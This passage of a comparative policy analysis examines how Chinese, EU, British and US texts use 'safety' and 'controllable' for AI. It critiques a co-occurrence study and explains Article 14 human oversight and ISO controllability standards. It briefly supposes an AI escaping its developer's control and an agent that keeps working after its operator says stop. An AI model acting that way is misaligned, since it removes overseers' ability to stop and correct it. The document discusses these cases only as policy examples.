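The Framework covers much more than the content of a chatbot's answers. The first edition divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms, and those that arise from its use. SESEC reports that Framework 2.0 adds a third class for wider effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs, energy use and harm to education. The new edition also organises its safety guidelines by stage of a system's life, whereas the first had separate guidelines for groups such as developers and users.

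*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the new edition and highlights its treatment of catastrophic ones. The drafters warn that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They propose that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. None of the standard's 31 risks mentions such weapons, though a question about a terrorist attack could fall under "terrorism or extremism".

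The drafters also discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. They recommend "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and their appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. The official English also uses "loss of control" when discussing weapons, where it means the spread of dangerous knowledge rather than an AI system escaping oversight. Counting the phrase in the English text would therefore mix up two different risks.

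Framework 2.0 introduces five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore pose a low risk as a homework helper in one school and a much higher one if it controlled a national power grid. The 2025 standard takes some account of use by requiring stronger protection in fields such as medicine and finance, but its 90 percent mark is the same for every service.

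The Framework is not binding, so how much it changes for developers depends on what regulators do with it. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and find its proposals on open-source models unsatisfying. However, they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grading.

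Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, although both editions came with official English translations and the first was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The regulators released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first edition had already led to Chinese standards. The domestic focus makes the Framework better evidence of what officials believe, but Sheehan and Singer still expect political content to remain the priority in binding rules.

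In early 2024, long-term risks took up one sentence in a text that companies used for filing. They have since moved to Framework 2.0, which lists specific countermeasures for them but has less force, because a company can launch a chatbot without adopting any of these measures.

### Health, safety and fundamental rights in the AI Act

The AI Act does not define "safety" on its own. Under Article 1, the law protects health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. "Safety" here mostly means freedom from physical harm, and other kinds of harm come under rights. If a recruitment program rejects women because they are women, EU lawyers would call this a threat to fundamental rights. The Chinese standard treats sex discrimination in a chatbot's answers as a 安全 risk, so a search for "safety" would find discrimination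 only in the Chinese rules, although both sets cover it.

The Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. It must also use suitable data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a documented check against these requirements. The provider can do this itself for most purposes on the list, but many products need an outside body to do it.

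The Act sets no percentages like those in the Chinese standard. A provider decides which tests suit its system and has to defend that decision if an authority asks. Harmonised standards should eventually supply more detail, but the standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was one reason for amending the law.

The 2026 amendments, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026, a company that sells recruitment software in the EU therefore does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although data-protection and equality law already apply to it. The Chinese standard is already in use, and someone who compared only the wording of the Chinese and EU rules would miss this difference in timing.

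An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, but does not have to test the chatbot's opinions. The Act has no equivalent of the Chinese list of political risks, and illegal content online is mainly covered by other EU and national laws.

The company that develops the underlying model has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and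 protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It names four systemic risks that they must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk and explain them to the European Commission's AI Office. By late 2025, China's Framework 2.0 also covered loss of control and help with these weapons, though only the EU's version rests on a legal duty.

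### British and American usage

Britain has no general AI law. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, beginning with "safety, security and robustness". What counts as safe therefore depends on the product. The medicines regulator decides whether diagnostic software is safe for patients, and the transport authorities decide whether self-driving cars are safe. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a launch.

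British law also uses "safety" for content. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires many platforms and search services to protect users from illegal material, such as terrorist content, and to protect children from some legal but harmful material. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that the law covers some chatbots. Britain and China can therefore both treat the content of a chatbot's answer as a safety matter, but they differ over which content is unsafe. A British service can publish calls to abolish the monarchy, while calls to overthrow the socialist system fall under the first risk listed in the Chinese standard.

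In the United States, the usual technical definition of safety is in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The framework treats security, privacy and fairness as separate qualities of a trustworthy system.

Some states have gone further. A California law of 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report critical safety incidents, but they do not need state approval before launching a model. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. This idea of safety is much narrower than the federal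 framework's. A chatbot that recommended a fatal dose to one patient would be unsafe under the framework's definition but would fall far below California's threshold.

### A count of the words near "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that such differences go beyond regulatory style because the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary to govern different objects. In their view, the EU governs a product that needs a certificate, the United States a system that engineers can improve, and China a part of the social infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and believe that technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

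They analysed official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They treated fixed expressions such as "high risk" as single terms and used software to divide the Chinese text into words. They then recorded which terms appeared together in every run of 15 consecutive words in each collection.

To measure how closely two terms belong together, Guo and Zhang use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

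NPMI = log₂ [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x, y) is the share that contains both. If "safety" and "health" each occur in 200 of a collection's 1,600 windows, they would share 25 windows by chance. If they actually share 100, four times as many, the top of the formula is log₂ 4, or 2. They then share one window in 16, so the bottom is log₂ 16, or 4, and the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the terms occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they only occur together.

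The table shows the two highest-scoring neighbours of "safety", or 安全, in each collection.

| Collection | Neighbour | Score | Windows with the neighbour | Of these, windows that also have "safety" or 安全 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| EU | security | 0.319 | 866 | 460 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| United States | reliability | 0.342 | 15 | 12 |
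| China | 稳定 (stability) | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |
| China | 测评 (testing) | 0.226 | 105 | 99 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that safety means protection from physical harm in the EU, sound engineering in the United States and social order in China. Their conclusion broadly fits what the rules require of developers, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than the scores suggest.

The American result seems to come from one sentence or passage. Because the window moves one word at a time, each occurrence of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so it probably appears only once in the American collection, close to "safety". The same is true of "reliability". If so, the collection cannot include the full AI Risk Management Framework, which discusses both qualities at length.

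The choice of documents is a wider problem, because Guo and Zhang name only examples of the texts they used. The most frequent term in their American table is "automated system", with 209 occurrences, compared with 151 for "AI" and 26 for "safety". "Automated systems" is the characteristic phrase of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, before the study's period begins. If much of the American text comes from there, the counts mostly reflect a civil rights document from an earlier administration. President Trump also revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

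The EU score is based on far more text, but it partly reflects a stock phrase. The AI Act repeats "health, safety and fundamental rights" many times, so "health" scores highly. "Fundamental rights" shares 568 windows with "safety", compared with 715 for "health", but scores only 0.199 because the formula corrects for how often rights come up elsewhere. The high score for "health" means that the word rarely appears in the EU texts without "safety", and isn't evidence that EU lawmakers care less about rights.

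The Chinese word 稳定 ("stability") can describe a stable society or a machine that runs without interruption. The 2025 standard's section on the "stability and continuity" of services deals with backups. Guo and Zhang read the word as social order but do not separate the two meanings. The word probably occurs about nine times in their Chinese collection, so a few technical uses would change the result. The gap between "stability" and the next word, "testing", is also small.

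### The merged word in the Chinese count

Guo and Zhang count 安全 as one term but "safety" and "security" as two, so 安全 is bound to be more common and to appear near a wider range of words. Their counts imply that it occurs in about 37 percent of the Chinese windows, while "safety" occurs in about 22 percent of the EU windows and 14 percent of the American ones. Counting windows that contain "safety", "security" or both raises the EU and American shares to about 27 and 25 percent. Comparing one broad word with one narrow one therefore accounts for about a third of the gap with the EU and half of the gap with the United States.

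The merging also affects the study's claim that 安全 is a "super-node" in China, a word that ties technical subjects to political ones. Guo and Zhang count links using degree centrality, the share of other terms in the network that a term is linked to. 安全 scores 0.286 and ranks first in China. "Safety" has the same score in the EU and American networks, though it ranks lower there. They also measure betweenness, which is how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. On this measure 安全 scores 0.051, far below "research and development" at 0.298 and "algorithm" at 0.286.

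The window may cover much more text than its 15-word length suggests. Guo and Zhang chose 15 words to match a complex clause, but their scores imply only about 7,400 windows for the EU, and the AI Act alone runs to tens of thousands of words. Most likely, their software removed most words before counting, so 15 remaining terms span a long passage. Two terms in the same window might then come from different sentences, or even different articles.

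The findings also match the hypotheses suspiciously well in places. Guo and Zhang predicted that American texts would link safety to robustness and reliability, which came first and second, and that Chinese texts would link it to "stability", which came first. These matches are less impressive because the researchers selected the documents, wrote the dictionary of fixed expressions and protected some terms from the filter that removed weak links. Their summary of the five closest neighbours in China includes "filing" but omits six words with higher scores, including "principles" and "threat". They do not report whether other documents or window lengths give the same result. For the EU, they predicted "fundamental rights" and "market" but not "health", yet they still describe the hypothesis as strongly supported.

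Guo and Zhang acknowledge some limits, including that policy texts may differ from what officials do. They also cite a 2024 comparison of generative AI rules by Luna and colleagues, which found that countries agree on abstract goals such as safety but differ in the procedures they write. This claim is more modest, and the rules support it better.

### Different objects or different priorities

If the three systems governed different objects, all three would rarely address the same harm. Three examples show that whether they do depends on the harm.

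| Harm | China | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Framework 2.0, not binding | Binding duties for developers of the most capable models | Tests by agreement with developers | California's law; voluntary federal tests |
| A model produces discriminatory answers about job applicants | Nine discrimination risks in the standard | Equality law now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Equality law | Civil-rights law |
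| A chatbot calls for the overthrow of the political system | First risk in the standard | No rule in the AI Act | No general AI rule | No general AI rule |

For biological weapons, all four governments are concerned with a model's ability to help an attacker. Their experts could put the same questions to the same model and compare the results, even though only some of the governments could penalise the developer. Discrimination is harder to compare because the Chinese standard tests what a chatbot writes, while the AI Act deals more with decisions about people. Still, a developer who removed a bias against older applicants would make progress under both.

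Guo and Zhang's argument is strongest for political content. No technical adjustment would let an EU authority accept a Chinese test result on "socialist core values" as evidence of safety, because nothing in the AI Act corresponds to those values. Similarly, a Chinese regulator who received an EU conformity assessment for a recruitment system would learn about the system's data, records and human oversight, but not whether its answers about Chinese history were acceptable.

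## Controllable: suppliers, technology and system behaviour

The Chinese word 可控 (kěkòng) means "able to be controlled". Like "controllable" in English, it leaves open who has control and what they control. Chinese policy texts use it in three senses.

| Sense | Who has control | What they control | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Chinese users and the Chinese state | Chips, software and services that China depends on | A foreign supplier stops providing updates |
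| Development | The state | How a technology develops and spreads | Companies introduce AI into hospitals before regulators have written rules for it |
| Behaviour | People who operate or supervise a system | What the system does | An AI agent keeps working after its operator tells it to stop |

A system's supply can be controllable when its behaviour is not, and vice versa. A Chinese model that runs on Chinese chips may still fail to follow its operator's instructions, while an American model that stops on command may suddenly become unavailable in China if its developer withdraws it. English speakers who read about "controllable AI" probably think first of a system's behaviour, so they are most likely to misread texts about suppliers.

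The longer phrase 自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng) usually has the supply-chain sense. 自主 means "independent" or "deciding for oneself", and translators have rendered the phrase as both "indigenous and controllable" and "independent and controllable". *大数据安全与自主可控* (Chen Zuoning and colleagues, 2015), which discusses China's dependence on foreign computing infrastructure, uses "independence and controllability" in its own English title. The phrase 安全可控, "secure and controllable" or "safe and controllable", is harder to interpret. It first became well known abroad through rules on what technology banks could buy, and officials now also use it for AI systems.

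### The bank rules

In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government bodies issued Document 39, which told banks to adopt 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") information technology. *网络安全变革及对中国银行业的影响* (2015), a guide for banks by the accounting firm KPMG, reproduces the definition. Technology qualified if it met a bank's information security needs and if three kinds of risk were 可控 ("controllable"). Here 可控 refers to the bank's control of risks rather than of machines.

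Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explain the three risks:

- **Technical risk** is the danger that a bank cannot identify, monitor and control the faults in a product it uses. The supplier has to give the bank enough knowledge and tools to do so.
- **Outsourcing risk** covers lost expertise, interrupted business and leaked information when a bank relies on outside contractors.
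- **Supply-chain risk** is the danger that a bank cannot get repairs, support or upgrades, because someone has cut off the supply or because of intellectual property restrictions, and that its systems then fail.

From 2015, each bank was to increase its use of such technology by at least 15 percent a year until it reached 75 percent at the end of 2019. A bank starting from zero would reach exactly 75 percent by adding 15 percentage points a year for five years. Banks also had to spend at least 5 percent of their annual technology budgets on related research.

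The definition did not exclude foreign products. But in December 2014 the bank regulator and the industry ministry issued a more detailed guide, Document 317, which divided bank technology into 10 categories and 68 subcategories and set requirements for each. For 2015, the guide focused on new purchases of fairly mature products, such as network equipment, storage and smaller servers. For mainframes, operating systems and databases, where banks depended heavily on foreign suppliers, the main task was to research alternatives.

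The law firm BCLP reported that companies would have to disclose source code, the human-readable instructions that programs are built from. They would also have to set up research centres in China and build "ports" through which Chinese officials could monitor data processed by their hardware. Foreign companies objected that disclosure could expose their intellectual property, weaken security and break American export-control law.

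The German industry association Bitkom, in *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation*, predicted that the 75 percent target would exclude foreign companies from this market "almost without exception". Bitkom and other European associations wrote to the European Commission in a joint letter that BusinessEurope (2015) dates to 25 February. American associations sent their own letter. The US trade representative also raised the rules in a 2015 review, according to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions*.

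Chinese regulators responded in early 2015 by clarifying Document 317. According to KPMG, they wrote that a product's nationality was not a necessary factor, and that suppliers of bundled software could show that it came from a lawful source instead of owning the intellectual property. KPMG also saw considerable room to negotiate over source code. But the regulators still asked banks in their annual survey to record each supplier's country, so companies had some reason to doubt the assurance about nationality.

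"Secure and controllable" was an accurate translation, and Chinese readers faced the same uncertainty as foreign ones. Chen and colleagues report that some people in China thought independent control meant buying Chinese products, while others disagreed. They suggest that a foreign company might qualify by sharing intellectual property, forming a joint venture or opening a technical centre in China. They also note that the guide had not yet set criteria for independent control. The lack of criteria caused the dispute, and a different English translation would not have resolved it.

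The regulators suspended Document 317 in a notice dated 13 April 2015, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. USITO, which represents American technology companies in Beijing, heard this from Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China. He said some provisions did not fit China's national principles, but that the government still expected the regulator to improve banks' security. By September, associations from North America, Europe and Japan were jointly submitting *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015).

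### Government technology

In May 2014 China announced a security review for important technology products and their suppliers, and first used it for cloud services sold to the Party and government agencies. USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Thoughts on Cybersecurity Review Regime* describes the main test as "security and controllability". The reviewers wanted to prevent suppliers from illegally controlling or interrupting users' systems, or from collecting users' data. Zhao Zeliang justified the review by citing Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

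The term 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") entered national legislation in July 2015. Article 25 of the National Security Law calls for core network technologies, critical infrastructure and important information systems to be 安全可控. The article sets no threshold for suppliers to meet.

Zhejiang Online (2016) reports that Xi Jinping distinguished technologies China could import, as long as they were 安全可控, from those it had to develop itself. The phrase therefore did not simply mean "domestic". Still, a supplier whose government might order it to cut off Chinese customers could find it difficult to qualify, however good its product.

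### Did the Cybersecurity Law change the word?

The drafts of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law do not support the idea that its phrase 安全可信 ("secure and trustworthy") was a milder replacement for 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"). Under Article 14 of the first draft, from July 2015, governments were to support the development and use of network security technology. DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (First Draft)* (2015) has neither "controllable" nor "trustworthy" in that article.

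The second draft, a year later, directed governments to promote 安全可信 network products and services. The legislature described these words as an addition (增加) in its account of the changes, which DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016) prints in Chinese and English. They remained in Article 16 of the final law, available in English as DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). The drafters may have preferred a less controversial phrase than the one in the bank rules, but 安全可控 had never been in that passage for them to remove.

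English readers had little chance of following this. DigiChina's translation of the legislature's account renders 安全可信 as "secure and reliable" and later in the same paragraph as "secure and trustworthy". The law firm Covington (2016) used "secure and reliable", and USITO's *Second Draft of the Cyber Security Law Open for Comment* used "secure and trusted". When the law passed in November, an Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times (2016) described a provision on "secure and controllable" technology. Translated back into Chinese, these versions would become three different phrases, 安全可靠, 安全可信 and 安全可控.

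Commentators at the time doubted that the new phrase had a new meaning. The law firms Covington and Hogan Lovells both noted its resemblance to "secure and controllable", and Hogan Lovells thought it therefore needed further explanation. The European Chamber (2016), which represents European companies in China, asked officials to explain how 自主可控, 安全可控, 安全可靠 and 安全可信 differed. It also asked whether the standards that the committee TC260 was writing to evaluate 安全可控 would apply to the other three terms.

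On 11 November 2016, four days after the Cybersecurity Law passed, Zhao Zeliang treated "secure and reliable", "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable" as equivalent, according to USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law*. He said the terms applied only to products and services that would go into critical infrastructure and might affect national security, and that China would treat foreign and domestic products equally. USITO's members still worried about the rules' broad scope and a drafting process that mostly involved Chinese officials and companies.

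Chinese writers can distinguish 可控 (controllable) from 可信 (trustworthy). In *自由与安全* (2021), an article on data leaving China, the legal scholar Xu Ke requires important data to be 可控, which he calls a hard constraint, and other data only to be 可信, a soft one. If the Cybersecurity Law had followed this distinction, its use of 可信 might have signalled a weaker requirement, but the official responsible for explaining the law denied that there was a difference.

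The choice also had little direct legal effect, because Article 16 addresses the central and provincial governments. It tells them to promote certain products, without a date or a test, and gives suppliers no duty. Suppliers had more to fear from Article 35, which requires a national security review when operators of critical infrastructure buy products that might affect national security. In May 2017 the cyberspace regulator issued trial measures for these reviews, and they named 安全性 and 可控性, "security" and "controllability", as the main subjects of review. The word that had alarmed foreign companies was therefore back within six months, in the rules that decided whether they could sell. (These are the law's original article numbers. An amendment of October 2025 inserted a new Article 3, as the translation by the Japanese trade organisation JETRO (2026) shows, and so moved the later ones.)

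### "Safe, reliable and controllable" AI

China's wording on "controllable" AI developed alongside its rules on suppliers. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which calls for 人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展, the "safe, reliable and controllable development" of AI. Here 可控 ("controllable") describes the development of AI. Just before this phrase, the plan calls on officials to anticipate risks and guide the technology, so the phrase mainly concerns the state's ability to steer AI.

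Xi shortened the formula at a Politburo study session in October 2018 by dropping the word for development. Officials were to ensure that AI was 安全、可靠、可控. The omission made the phrase more ambiguous, since "AI" could now mean the whole field or the systems in use. At the same session, Xi demanded that China keep key AI technologies "firmly in its own hands", which expressed the supply-chain idea without using 可控.

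Later texts focus more on how individual systems behave. A government expert committee's 2019 governance principles state, under the heading 安全可控, that AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. The committee's 2021 ethical norms are more specific and say that people should be able to leave an interaction with an AI system or stop the system at any time. An inspector could test whether a system allows this, but the norms are not binding and do not set a time limit for the system to stop.

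The older senses remained in use. In DigiChina's translation, CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security calls for the "secure and controllable" development of sensors, chips and basic algorithms, and connects this to ending foreign suppliers' "stranglehold". It also applies the phrase to the development of AI as a whole. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in its official English version, asks countries to make AI technologies "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Here "controllable" could refer to either how AI is developed or how it behaves. In China's position paper on autonomous weapons, "manageable" is another translation of 可控.

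In November 2025 Li Mingzheng, China's vice-minister of justice, said China must guard against risks so that AI "develops in a safe, reliable, and controllable manner". China Daily reported that officials at the same forum wanted precise legal limits, ethics guidelines and technical standards. Li used 可控 ("controllable") to describe the path of the technology's development, as the State Council's plan had eight years earlier.

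The formula is a weak commitment in every version because it does not specify who must act or what would show that AI had become uncontrollable. It is useful to foreign readers mainly as a sign of the more detailed rules that officials may write later.

### Xi's remarks of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The Chinese summary of Xi's speech uses 可控 ("controllable") twice, to describe different things.

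| | Chips and software | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 构建自主可控、协同运行的人工智能基础软硬件系统 | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 |
| Literal translation | Build a basic AI software and hardware system that is independent and controllable and whose parts work together | Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable |
| English in AI Safety in China | "self-reliance in advanced chips and foundational software" | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |

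The passage on chips follows a call to master core technologies, including high-end chips and basic software. Party texts call such products "key core technologies", a term that Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) explains as technologies that give a country a critical strategic advantage. Officials use the term most often for things that Chinese companies cannot make or can only make with foreign parts or expertise. American export controls made this dependence an urgent concern, and Asia Society's *Technology* (2024) lists reducing American leverage among Xi's reasons for seeking self-reliance.

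One test of progress on this passage is whether a Chinese laboratory could still train and run an advanced model if foreign companies stopped selling it chips, design tools and software. Whether the model had an off switch would not affect the result. A chip plant that ran entirely on Chinese equipment would be 自主可控 even if it produced chips for a dangerous AI system.

The passage on risk calls on officials to speed up work on laws, ethical guidelines and rules for using AI, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. AI Safety in China called this one of the most specific descriptions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to then. An inspector could check whether the monitoring system existed, which incidents it covered and who had the authority to shut down a model.

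Even this passage is ambiguous. Laws and rules for using AI would help the state steer the technology, and an emergency response might include stopping a misbehaving system. Xi probably meant both, but the summary does not define "emergency".

The translation "self-reliance" conveys the purpose of the chips passage well and keeps it from being mistaken for a safety measure, but it hides the repeated 可控 from English readers. A literal translation would show the repetition but could suggest that Xi wanted chips with a shutdown mechanism. The freer translation is safer for readers judging what China has undertaken to do about AI risk. Any count of how often Chinese leaders mention controllable AI should use the Chinese texts and separate out 自主可控 first.

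### What the standards define

Engineers define the term more narrowly. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI vocabulary, defines controllability as a property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how the system functions. China's AI vocabulary standard, GB/T 41867-2022, translates 可控性 as "controllability" and defines it in nearly the same way. Both definitions require the ability to intervene (干预), so someone who can only watch a system or read its records does not control it.

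ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, turns this idea into a framework for engineers. If a remote operator has to take over a self-driving lorry, for example, the operator must first be able to observe its state, such as its speed and what its sensors detect. The system then transfers control. Engineers need to know what this transfer costs and how long it takes, since a lorry on a motorway travels some 25 metres a second. They also plan for uncertainty during the transfer, such as the lorry braking just as the operator begins to steer. Finally, they test whether the whole process works as designed.

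These definitions match across the two languages, so they are useful for comparing AI systems, but they don't establish what 可控 means in a speech or a purchasing rule.

The definition of "controllable" in ISO/IEC 22989 accepts control by any external agent. The standard recognises that designers have to decide which agent can control which part of a system, and the candidates include the supplier, the user and a regulator. If a Chinese power company runs an American model that the developer can switch off from California, the system is controllable in the ISO sense because an external agent can intervene. The same switch prevents the system from being 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), because it gives a foreign supplier control over it.

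China's own standards contain a second definition that covers this case. GB/T 36630, the series TC260 was drafting when the European Chamber asked about it, was published in 2018. It describes a technology product as 安全可控 if it protects the user's rights to decide what happens to their data, control the product and choose between products. The official English title also uses "controllability". These rights closely match the demands Zhao Zeliang made of suppliers in November 2016. According to the Macau Daily Times, he said suppliers must not exploit their position to take users' data, must not illegally control users' systems, and must not harm competition or consumers.

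ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, instead defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Engineers rate it from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. A car whose brakes fail gradually may be more controllable than one whose steering locks without warning, even if nobody can switch off either system. "Controllable" therefore has a precise engineering meaning only when a text cites the standard, and Chinese leaders do not cite one in their speeches.

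### English and EU wording

American and EU texts usually have separate expressions for the ideas that Chinese covers with 可控.

| Sense | EU texts | American texts |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | "Technological sovereignty", "strategic autonomy", "high-risk suppliers" | "Secure supply chains", "foreign adversary" |
| Development | "Controlled environment" for testing new AI under supervision | "Responsible" development or innovation |
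| Behaviour | "Human oversight" | The ability to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system |

Chinese and Western concerns about technology suppliers overlap more than the vocabulary suggests. A 2019 American executive order on technology supply chains restricts products from companies "controlled by" a foreign adversary. The fear that a foreign government could interfere through a supplier resembles the reasoning behind China's security reviews. But American and European officials would not normally call their preferred products "controllable", and more often call the suppliers "trusted".

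The word "controllable" is rare in EU law. The nearest wording in the AI Act is in Recital 27, part of the explanatory introduction, which says that AI should function so that humans can appropriately control and oversee it. Article 14, which is binding, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, including stopping the system and disregarding its output.

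Several features of EU law probably explain the difference. The AI Act places duties on particular people and companies, so it has to specify who must be able to do what, and the word "controllable" specifies neither. Related words already have other legal meanings. A "controller" in data-protection law is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and "control" in merger law is decisive influence over a company. "Controllable" is also hard to translate consistently across the EU's languages, since *contrôle* in French often means checking or inspecting rather than directing.

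The AI Act regulates products and their uses, while the EU handles dependence on foreign suppliers mainly through other policies, such as the Chips Act of 2023. A Chinese translator who used 可控 for both "human oversight" and "technological sovereignty" would combine two subjects that EU lawmakers keep in separate laws. A European company could meet the AI Act's human oversight requirement (Article 14) with a model, chips and cloud service all from the United States.

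## Human control, human oversight and loss of control

Policy texts often use "human control" and "human oversight" interchangeably, and American officials have long preferred "human judgment" when discussing weapons, but the three terms can describe different arrangements. In the strict sense, control means that people decide what a system does. Oversight means that they watch it and can intervene. Judgment means that they weigh beforehand whether to use it.

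The table applies these meanings to a drone that searches for enemy artillery.

| | Designer's task | Operator's task |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Make the drone wait for approval before it fires, and show the operator enough to decide | Approve or refuse each strike |
| Oversight | Provide a clear display, warnings and a stop function that works | Watch the drone and stop it if something goes wrong |
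| Judgment | Test the drone and document where it is unreliable | Decide whether to launch it in this place, at this time, with these civilians nearby |

A commander who launches a drone after careful thought and then loses radio contact has exercised judgment but has neither control nor oversight. An operator who has to approve a strike every few seconds formally has control but has little time to think. Few policy texts use these terms this strictly, so readers have to check what each text requires.

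### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires oversight. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated English text as of July 2026). Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

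Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do. If a company uses software to rank job applicants, for example, its staff must be able to:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice if it starts putting every applicant over 50 at the bottom
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the rankings correctly
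- decide not to use the software for a particular vacancy, or override or reverse its ranking
- intervene in the software's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state

Paragraph 4 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it does not oblige anyone to check every ranking. The provider has to supply these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 also requires deployers to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a manager who has all of these and accepts the software's first choice every time exercises very little control.

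Paragraph 5 comes closer to requiring control. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, and authorities have strong reasons to use such systems in those fields.

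The article also leaves some engineering questions open, such as how quickly a system must stop. A forthcoming European standard, EN 18229-1, will offer methods for turning the legal duties into engineering measures, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

### One article in four languages

The French version that the European Union (2024) published in its Official Journal has the heading *Contrôle humain*, literally "human control". The Council of the EU's German text has *Menschliche Aufsicht* and the European Union's Spanish text has *Supervisión humana*, both close to "human oversight". The table compares these headings with related wording elsewhere in the Act.

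| English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (heading) | Contrôle humain | Menschliche Aufsicht | Supervisión humana |
| "effectively overseen" (Article 14) | un contrôle effectif | wirksam beaufsichtigt | vigilados de manera efectiva |
| "monitor" (Article 14) | surveiller | überwachen | vigilar |
| "control measures" against risks (Article 9) | mesures de contrôle | Kontrollmaßnahmen | medidas de control |
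| records "under their control" (Article 19) | sous leur contrôle | ihrer Kontrolle unterliegen | bajo su control |

French uses *contrôle* for both "oversight" and "control", while German and Spanish use separate words. The heading *contrôle humain* is less surprising to French readers than a literal translation suggests, because *contrôle* often means checking. The heading also does not create a stricter duty, because under the list in paragraph 4 a provider has to give users essentially the same five abilities in France as in Germany.

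The heading can still mislead people when the phrase is used outside the Act. A French minister who promises *contrôle humain* of AI may mean only what Article 14 requires. An English newspaper could reasonably translate the phrase as "human control", a term that diplomats use in negotiations about weapons and that suggests people make the decisions.

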